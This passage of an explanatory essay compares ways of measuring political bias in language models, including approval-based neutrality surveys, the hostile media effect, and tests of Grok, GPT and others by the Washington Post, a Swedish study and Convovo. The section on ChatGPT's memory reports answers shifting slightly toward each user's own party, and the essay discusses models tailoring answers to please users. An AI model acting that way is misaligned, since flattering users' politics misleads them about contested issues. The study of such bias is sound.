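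The choice of judge can matter even more than the definition. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government around the world, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Overall, the judges found bias in 39% of the articles in Grokipedia, which xAI's Grok model writes, and in 29.7% of those in Wikipedia. But Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same. This is compatible with the findings of Wessel and colleagues, who replaced one definition with another instead of removing it. A model given no definition may apply something close to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which probably appeared many times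 in its training data.

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, although the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. The researchers also compared the ratings with experts' scores for the ideology of each politician's party. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people, while Wikipedia favoured the latter group. The experts' scores explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

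Length may account for part of the gap in neutrality. Earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's, and those in this study still averaged about 6,500 words, so a judge had more chances to find a slanted sentence. Length alone would not explain why the bias favoured particular ideologies. The size of the gap is also uncertain because it depends on which model rates the articles. Claude rated 15% of Grokipedia's articles and 35% of Wikipedia's as neutral. DeepSeek's figures were 84% and 90%, which would suggest that both encyclopedias are largely free of bias.

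## Bias as what opposing audiences perceive

If the verdict on a text depends so heavily on who judges it, one option is to ask people who disagree about the subject. On this view, a chatbot's answer about abortion is biased if people on one side of the debate approve of it less than people on the other side do. An auditor can measure this with a survey, without needing a true value, a political centre or a list of everything the answer could have mentioned.

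The argument for this view is that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, so those people should judge whether a model is neutral. A mediator in a pay dispute has to be neutral because otherwise the union or the employer will walk out, and once one of them has left, it doesn't help that an outside expert thinks the process was fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a study by Jonathan Stray and four colleagues, applies this reasoning to language models. They argue that one source everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by a rival camp. They accept that some models should be advocates, but they think the public needs some widely used models that all sides trust.

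Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, asks whether people on both sides would say that an answer fairly includes their view. He bases this test on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. He also considers a simpler standard, that a neutral model never changes anyone's politics. An experiment prompted this: conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Stray rejects the standard because a developer who trained a model to have no effect on votes would be training it to withhold good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. A shift towards Biden is therefore not evidence of bias in itself.

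### How Americans rated 24 models

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, so a company's reputation could not directly affect the ratings.

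Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times the level for Google, and second strongest for Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

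One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. People rated the answer as left-leaning.

The most informative part of the result is that Democrats and Republicans both reported a slant to the left. If people had simply been seeing hostility to their own side, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right. Republicans reported a larger slant than Democrats did, so party still affected how much slant people saw.

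The ranking of companies was less stable. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering the major models released by late summer 2025, in which people rated Grok the furthest left and Gemini close to neutral. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five leading models. *The Washington Post* has since modelled its own test on the study's questions.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. People then saw less slant in the answers, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better. Harrison notes that the new answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments for both sides, so the instruction sometimes changed more than the tone. But slant ratings can't distinguish an answer that covers more of the issue from one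 that only sounds more cautious. Hall adds that a model that avoids taking sides may reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant.

### Maximum equal approval

A reader could find no slant in an answer, such as a refusal, and still think it useless. Stray's definition of neutrality therefore requires approval to be high as well as equal.

Suppose that an issue has two sides. For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the first side's approval of the answer and s₂(x, y) the second side's, each from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

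y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

Stray and colleagues call this the answer of maximum equal approval. In a made-up example, a chatbot could answer a question about a carbon tax in five ways:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argues against the tax | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | Yes |
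| Leans towards the tax | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Makes both cases | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that makes both cases. That answer has the smallest gap of the remaining four, so it is the neutral one.

In theory, the gap between the two sides' approval can be closed completely. Along the frontier, one side's approval rises only when the other's falls, so the two are equal at one point at most. That point exists if some answers on the frontier please the first side more, others please the second side more, and small changes of wording can produce everything in between. Using the ratio of the two scores, or the lower of the two, would identify the same point. In practice, a survey can cover only a few answers, so the one it identifies as neutral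 is the best of those, and someone might still write a better one.

This standard involves a trade-off that Overton pluralism does not, because adding a viewpoint to an answer may lower its approval among people who dislike that viewpoint but never lowers its Overton score.

### What 7,434 people approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are closely divided, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they picked one survey question to define the sides, such as whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases. They collected ten prompts per issue, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against". They adapted almost all of the prompts from real Reddit posts.

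Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers of up to about 150 words (1,600 in total). Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length and ended without taking a side. The researchers varied which side came first.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is strong disagreement, 0.5 is neither agreement nor disagreement, and 1 is strong agreement. The average scores, grouped by whether participants took the more conservative or the more liberal position on the issue, were:

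| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

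(Some of the differences do not match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

The default answers of every model except Grok pleased the liberal side more. GPT had the widest gap by default but almost none when it followed the recipe for a balanced answer, so it can write with little lean but normally doesn't. Switching from default to balanced answers raised approval on the conservative side by 0.08 and lowered it on the liberal side by 0.03. This fits the earlier finding that an instruction to be neutral mattered most to Republicans.

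Grok's small average gap is misleading because its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these differences cancelled out. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 issues and had the smallest gap of the frontier answers on 12.

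Each side's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer arguing its own case, a surprisingly small drop of under 10%. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Because the balanced answers gave each side a paragraph of the same length, Stray and colleagues attributed these larger drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

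The study overstates these levels of approval by calling them high. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to indifference than to "agree", which counts as 0.75. Average scores on either side rarely passed 0.70. Approval was also lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged, which is when a neutral answer would be most useful.

The results support defining the sides issue by issue. Most participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions about labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual left–right division poorly. The direction of the lean also varied. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most default answers pleased the conservative side more.

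### Approval, fairness and bias move together

Participants also rated whether the answer was fair, whether it was biased against their view, whether it included their view and whether it summarised the issue well. Experts treat these as separate matters. An answer can include a view and still be unfair to it, and few people may approve of a good summary of the evidence. But all five ratings were positively correlated, most of them strongly. "Biased against my view" correlated least with the others, which Stray and colleagues attribute to its being the only negative statement. Earlier research on newspapers similarly found that readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness and completeness all reflected a single underlying attitude.

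In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray stressed that a survey should ask whether an answer fairly represents someone's view among others, not whether it is the text they want. His original proposal depended on this distinction, but readers barely make it. The correlations suggest that the wording of the question matters less than he expected. Similarly, in the study by Wessel and colleagues, changing the definition of political bias hardly affected people's ratings of news articles. The results are therefore robust to the choice of question, but someone who calls an answer biased may be saying little more than that they disliked it.

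Readers distinguish fairness from approval to some extent. When an answer gave both sides instead of arguing for theirs, their agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2% on average, much less than their approval did. Some people evidently recognised an answer as fair but wished it had agreed with them. A survey of bias may therefore do better to ask about fairness, even though the study's main measure is approval.

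Participants also rated whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. These ratings also correlated with approval, which matters because trust is the reason to care about approval. But people gave all their ratings on one screen after reading one short answer, which probably strengthened the correlations. The ratings don't show whether people would still trust a balanced chatbot after months of use.

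### When both sides see hostility

People who feel strongly about an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them. This hostile media effect is a serious problem for any test based on perceptions. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, and pro-Arab students gave it 6.7.

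The groups differed for two reasons. They reported seeing different things. Pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. They also applied different standards, since someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will regard an even split as a distortion. The gap in perceived bias remained after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each group thought the programmes contained. Surveying only well-informed people would not close the gap, because in both groups the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias.

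Stray replies that maximum equal approval doesn't depend on approval being high. He suggests that the best available answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. It would still be the fairest answer, because any other would satisfy fewer people on at least one side. He presents this as an advantage of the definition in his research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025).

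The reply works if both sides are equally quick to see hostility. Suppose 70% of one side and 50% of the other approve of a perfectly even answer, and the gap exists only because the second side is more suspicious of AI. The definition would then favour tilting the answer towards that side. This could happen in the United States. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, even when the researchers had told them nothing about its politics. It raises the possibility that right-wing coverage of "woke AI" had already influenced them.

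In the 2026 survey, at least, any such difference seems to have been small, since both sides approved of the balanced answers at almost the same rate. The hostile media effect also isn't universal. Vallone and colleagues didn't find it in pilot studies of articles about the 1980 presidential election, apparently because few participants still cared about the result. For the Beirut study they recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, whereas Stray and colleagues assigned issues to participants at random, regardless of how strongly they felt. The people who complain most about chatbots are probably more like the students, so a company that relied on complaints would get a worse picture than one that ran a survey.

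### Approval of pleasing falsehoods

People can approve of a false answer because they want it to be true. Hall concedes that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may not look neutral. He told Harrison that on some matters of fact or principle, other considerations may need to matter more than whether people perceive a slant.

Stray and colleagues answer mainly by limiting the definition's scope. They tested questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. This division is imprecise because most political questions mix facts and values. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that many disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe.

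The researchers also expect that if an answer includes a misleading argument for one side, people on the other side will object and its approval will fall. This is plausible when the other side knows enough to spot the error, but it offers no protection against a mistake that neither side notices or that both find agreeable. The study did not check the answers for accuracy, so, as the researchers say, it is still unknown whether the method favours true ones. Stray's 2025 proposal had included factual questions with well-established answers, which would test this directly.

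Of participants' comments on the balanced answers they liked, 66% praised the balance and 72% the clarity, but only 13% mentioned factual accuracy and 3% supporting evidence. The answers were too short to contain much evidence, so these figures don't prove that people are indifferent to it. But they suggest that people approve of answers mostly for qualities other than accuracy and evidence.

A chatbot could also tailor its answers to please each user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the midterms, with memory on and off. According to two AI judges, turning memory on shifted the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Training a model only on each user's approval would encourage such tailoring. Maximum equal approval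 discourages it by requiring both sides to judge the same text, but an auditor who tested only answers written without memory would miss it.

The evidence is mixed on how much people prefer answers that take their side. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. Yet participants in the 2026 survey preferred answers that argued for their own side. The survey is stronger evidence about what people like, because the researchers decided in advance which answers were one-sided and assigned them at random. In Hall's data, people may have called some answers unslanted because they liked them.

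### Whose approval counts

As with tests of equal treatment, someone has to decide which groups to compare. If a survey on the carbon tax included not only supporters and opponents but also people who want to ban fossil fuels outright, a different answer might count as neutral. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Slachmuijlder (2025) asks who would decide which perspectives are legitimate and which are fringe, and warns that people with more access to developers could influence the choice.

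Stray and colleagues propose choosing the sides from data about what people believe. If a survey has k sides, any group that holds similar views and makes up at least 1/k of the population should be represented. With four sides, the threshold is a quarter of the population. A view qualifies because enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. The rule would reduce an auditor's discretion, but someone would still have to choose k, the population and a measure of how similar two opinions are. The 2026 study did not use the rule. The researchers picked the issues themselves and assumed that each had two sides.

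Once a group counts as a side, its approval has the same weight whatever its size. If 90% of people support a policy and 10% oppose it, each opponent has nine times the influence of each supporter. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, who often have less power. Equal weighting also gives a small group a reason to withhold its approval until the answer moves towards its position. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could instead weight approval by the size of each side, though that would give up much of the protection.

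Another objection, from critics of formal equality, is that treating two sides alike when one is much more powerful helps to preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that the sides often disagree about which of them has more power, and that openly favouring the weaker one would drive the other to a different source. This reply follows from their aim of keeping everyone's trust, so it will not persuade someone who thinks justice matters more. Stray and colleagues accept that giving the sides unequal weight may sometimes be better, and leave the question to later work.

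Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality is unattainable, partly because it is subjective, and that developers should try to approximate it. Stray's approach is compatible with this because it assumes neutrality is subjective and looks for the answer that people with opposing views can best agree is fair. But in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray estimates that a survey may be able to handle only three to five groups per question, and a chatbot used around the world would need a different set of groups for each country and each dispute.

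## Why one model can be partisan by one test and neutral by another

Suppose that a government proposes to raise the minimum wage, and that 64% of the public support the rise. The best published estimate is that it would cost 100,000 jobs. Ten equally sound findings bear on whether the rise is a good idea, five of them for it and five against. A chatbot behaves as follows:

- When people ask it how many jobs would go, its answers average 100,000.
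- When they request an essay for or against the rise, it argues both sides equally well.
- When they ask an open question about the rise, it describes five findings for it and one against.
- When a researcher makes it choose a side 100 times, it backs the rise 64 times.
- When people read its answer to the open question, 70% of the rise's supporters approve of it and 45% of its opponents do.

Each definition of bias applies to some part of this behaviour:

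| Kind of bias | Baseline | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | The best estimate, 100,000 jobs | Average error of zero | Unbiased |
| Unequal treatment | Equally good essays for both sides | Equally good essays | Unbiased |
| Media bias | Five findings for, five against | Five for, one against | Biased towards the rise |
| Unrepresentative opinions | 64% public support | 64 choices in 100 | Unbiased |
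| Distance from the centre | An even split | 64 choices in 100 | Biased towards the rise |
| Unequal approval | The same approval from both sides | 70% and 45% | Biased towards the rise |

Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the tests examine different parts of the chatbot's writing. It can be good at estimating job losses and bad at writing overviews. An economist who wants a number and a speechwriter who has picked a side would both be well served. An undecided voter who asks an open question would get a bad overview, and the accurate estimate doesn't help that voter if the overview leaves it out.

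The two verdicts on the forced choices do conflict, since they concern the same 100 answers. With only two options, the formula for representativeness gives 1 − |0.64 − 0.64| = 1, a perfect score. But the chatbot is 14 points from an even split, and a model with no lean would back the rise 64 times or more only about once in 300 such tests. Retraining it to choose each side half the time would lower its representativeness to 0.86, because no model can meet both standards unless the public is evenly divided.

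Chance is also a poor explanation for the one-sided overview. There are 210 ways to pick six findings from ten, and only five of them include all the favourable findings, so a random draw would include them all 2.4% of the time. If the chatbot repeatedly makes the same selection, that rules out chance.

The approval figures are harder to interpret. If the readers divide as the public does, 61% of them approve overall (0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 45%), and a developer who looked only at the average might be satisfied. The 25-point gap shows that the two sides see the answer differently, but not why. Opponents may have noticed that four findings are missing, or they may distrust any answer that presents the other side's case. A researcher could test this by showing similar readers a version with three findings on each side. If the gap closed, that would show that the selection of findings had caused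 it.

### The same version of Grok in two tests

Real tests differ in their definitions, but also in the model versions and prompts they use and the countries whose politics they cover. Two tests from 2026 used the same version of Grok, which removes one of these differences.

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and looked at whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. This is a test of media bias in which the baseline is the presence of both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

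| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the conservative principles of its model Arya, yet Arya argued for the left far more often than for the right. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including on trans rights, where it argued only for the right. But its one-sided answers also leaned left more often than right.

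The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differed by one answer, which makes their order meaningless, while GPT and Gemini differed by 22, which is too many to dismiss. The baseline also uses a loose definition of a side. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory, and this counts as balance under the test.

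The Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, was far larger. A team led by Chalmers University of Technology took 107 policy proposals, mostly from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and social media posts, based on real users' requests. They wrote each request in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. In July and August 2026, they sent every version in Swedish to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts by whether they supported or opposed the proposal. The researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones when they published.

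On neutral requests, GPT wrote mostly balanced text about 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of them. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, probably more because of how the requests were worded than because of politics. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows that wording will write in favour.

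Two proposals about gender pull in opposite political directions. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The five models other than Grok favoured both on average, scoring +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second on a scale from −2 (wholly against) to +2 (wholly in favour). Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, taking the conservative side of both, which a habit of agreeing with the request can't explain.

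Grok also stood out on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where the other models averaged −0.03, and +1.43 on deporting foreigners immediately for minor offences, where they averaged +0.63. These scores are averages over very different texts. Its 77 texts on a third legal gender comprised 11 wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against, 20 wholly against and three refusals. Leaving out the refusals, the score is

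(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

So Grok's position on the same proposal depended heavily on the kind of text it had to write.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models tilted towards the Social Democrats, but the tilt was too small to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was on average 1.49 points from both the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) therefore reports no clear preference for any party.

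This measure of distance has a weakness because the study coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would therefore be one point away from a party that always gave mild answers and two points from one that always gave firm answers, whatever their policies. GPT wrote so much balanced text that its closeness to a party may mainly reflect the party's milder answers.

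The *Post* found Grok 4.3 mostly left-leaning by counting its left-leaning and right-leaning answers, while the Swedish researchers found it conservative by comparing it with five other models. Both findings can be true because a model can be further right than its competitors and still lean left, which fits the *Post*'s results. The tests also agree about gender, the one subject on which both reports single out Grok.

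GPT's results are harder to reconcile. It gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to the *Post* but wrote mostly balanced text on 72% of the Swedish proposals. The two tests used different versions of GPT and differed in country, language and type of request. Both tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its results offer a partial check. It was one-sided in 70% of its answers to the *Post* and wrote mostly balanced text on only 11 of the Swedish proposals. Since DeepSeek was not balanced on Swedish politics either, the difference in GPT's results may be due to the change of version, or to GPT reacting more than DeepSeek to the type of request.

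### Whether the answer depends on who asks

Neither test gave the models any information about the user. Regular users build up a history with a chatbot, and the Swedish researchers say they want to study the effects of that history next. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton University, designed its test of ChatGPT's memory before the midterms to measure such effects. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

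A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own ChatGPT account. Some were about candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as which candidate a Texas voter who cared most about the cost of living should choose. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much answers differed for reasons other than memory. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

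An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Part of this difference was a shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended how to vote outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for advice. Memory hardly changed the sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary, and the evidence for a shift towards the user's party is weaker than the evidence that memory makes some difference.

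The baseline here is the answer that the same person would have received without memory. None of the six verdicts on the minimum-wage chatbot uses this baseline. That chatbot would pass if it gave everyone the same slanted overview. A different chatbot might give supporters of the rise five findings for it and one against, and give opponents the reverse. If equal numbers of supporters and opponents used it, its answers would average three findings on each side, so an auditor who pooled them would find them balanced. Pooling would also hide the effect in the Princeton test if equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans took part.

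### Verdicts on Grok

The most lopsided figures for Grok come from a test that required it to choose a candidate. On 21 October 2026, a research team called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races. The team asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked Republicans in 92% of the races (International Business Times UK, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, 2026), and GPT picked Democrats in 97%.

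Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for minor candidates. A Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), gives counts that are less extreme. Grok chose a Republican in 952 of its 1,437 answers (66%) and refused in 375, while GPT chose a Democrat in 1,082 (75%) and refused in 313. When they did choose a candidate, each model still heavily favoured one party.

However, Grok chose a candidate much less often when Convovo turned off web search and included the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. It refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused the original question, so these results describe what a developer using the models directly would see, not what most voters would see.

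Together with earlier results, these tests give Grok almost every possible verdict:

| Test | Basis for the verdict | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| *AI’s Political Architecture* | Slant that Americans perceived | Furthest left of the major models in 2025 |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Equal treatment of both sides | 96% even-handed (Grok 4) |
| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Approval from each side | 0.60 from conservatives, 0.61 from liberals (Grok 4.1) |
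| Swiss referendums | Agreement with voters | 60%, with a "no" to most proposals |
| PoliticsBench | Distance from a centre of zero | About −8 on a scale from −100 to +100, not clearly different from zero |
| Miyazaki and Thompson | Choice of news sources | Cited the *New York Times* most |
| *The Washington Post* | Presence of both sides' arguments | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers (Grok 4.3) |
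| *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* | Comparison with five other models | More conservative on migration, crime and gender (Grok 4.3) |
| Convovo | Forced choice of a candidate | Republicans in 92% of its choices between the two parties (Grok 4.7) |

Someone who quoted a single row could call Grok left-wing, neutral or right-wing, depending on the row. Some rows are also weak evidence of any lean. For example, a model can cite a *New York Times* article and still write a conservative summary of it.

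### Definitions, versions, prompts and countries

Two verdicts differ purely because of their definitions only if both concern the same answers. The survey for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* meets that condition, since the texts and readers were the same for both verdicts. Grok's answers were neutral if equal average approval is enough, but on almost every issue they fell short of the frontier that maximum equal approval also requires. The Swedish texts are another example. A comparison with parties showed no significant preference, but a comparison with other models showed a clear conservative tendency on several subjects.

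Americans rated Grok furthest left in 2025, but in October 2026 it mostly chose Republicans. Changes between versions probably explain part of the difference. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found little change overall, with Grok the one noticeable exception. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out in the announcement from Chalmers University of Technology that Elon Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views. These facts fit a move to the right but don't establish how large it was, because the 2025 study measured readers' perceptions and the 2026 test measured forced choices. Measuring the move would require giving the old and new versions the same questions and having the same kind of judge rate the answers.

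Convovo tested the same models on the same races twice, and when the prompt and tools changed, Grok went from mostly choosing a candidate to almost always refusing. Wording also mattered in the Swedish study. When a request called a proposal a bad idea, all six models wrote against it at least 97% of the time, although none had mostly opposed any proposal by default.

The effect of the country is the least certain. The Swedish researchers report that in a similar test of US politics, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, whereas in Sweden no party was significantly closer to the models than another. They suggest that political context matters, because Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare, so a text that is left-wing in the US can be unremarkable in Sweden. But the results could also differ because eight parties are harder to tell apart statistically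 than two, or because the US test used other versions of the models. Testing the current models on both sets of issues would separate these explanations.

### Whether full neutrality is impossible

If a model can't satisfy every definition, perhaps no model can be neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue for something close to this. By political neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why nobody can fully achieve it:

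- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political views too.
- Doing nothing implicitly favours whichever side is stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

They add two technical reasons. Developers train models on biased text and on the judgements of biased people. Models also vary their answers at random, so one that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer.

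The minimum-wage case supports some of this. The forced choices have no neutral point that everyone must accept, because an even split and a match with the public are both defensible and the chatbot can't achieve both. Random variation is also a problem. Even if the developer corrected the overviews to average three findings on each side, one reader might still get five for the rise and one against.

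Other parts of the argument fit the case less well. An average error of zero in the estimate of job losses is not a moderate position between two parties, and two essays can be equally good without either being centrist. The point about doing nothing is hard to apply to a chatbot that refuses to discuss the rise, because it is unclear which side is stronger. Supporters are more numerous, but the existing law favors opponents. Refusing also leaves an advantage in place rather than adding to it, although this difference matters less if one side depends on the chatbot to be heard at all.

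The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the title *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* suggests. The developer might make the chatbot meet five of the six standards by changing only its overview, leaving just the even split unmet. Balancing the findings would correct the media bias, and a survey would show whether it also closed the gap in approval. The chatbot would still embody a belief that both sides deserve a hearing, as Fisher and colleagues could reply, but it could hold that belief and favour neither side of the dispute about wages. They partly concede this by allowing that specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

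Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the strong claim. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it. The first four concern a single answer, the next three a whole system, and the last all the systems that people use. For the minimum-wage chatbot, they would mean the following:

| Approximation | What the chatbot would do | Main drawback |
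|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss the rise | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | State the current minimum wage without assessing the rise | It may seem to endorse the current figure |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view of the rise | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Keep its overview but label it as favouring the rise | The overview is still slanted |
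| Uniform neutrality | Give the same answer whoever asks | It can't adapt to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopt each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | Publish a description of its political biases | People may be swayed even by a bias they know about |
| Neutrality through diversity | Compete with chatbots that lean other ways | Users must compare several chatbots and know how each leans |

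Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. Uniform neutrality requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of information about the user or setting. ChatGPT's use of memory in the Princeton test departs slightly from this standard and moves slightly towards reflective neutrality. The same shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore a small failure by one approximation and a small success by the other. It seems a stretch to call reflective neutrality neutral at all, since a chatbot could achieve it by telling every user that their side is right. In their own comparison, Fisher and colleagues mark it as lacking fairness, along with both kinds of transparency.

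Neutrality through diversity formally requires only that different systems' answers vary by more than some threshold. Convovo's results, in which GPT picks Democrats and Grok picks Republicans, show what this might look like in practice. Such a market clearly has variety, but a voter who consults only one of the two systems gets only one party's candidates.

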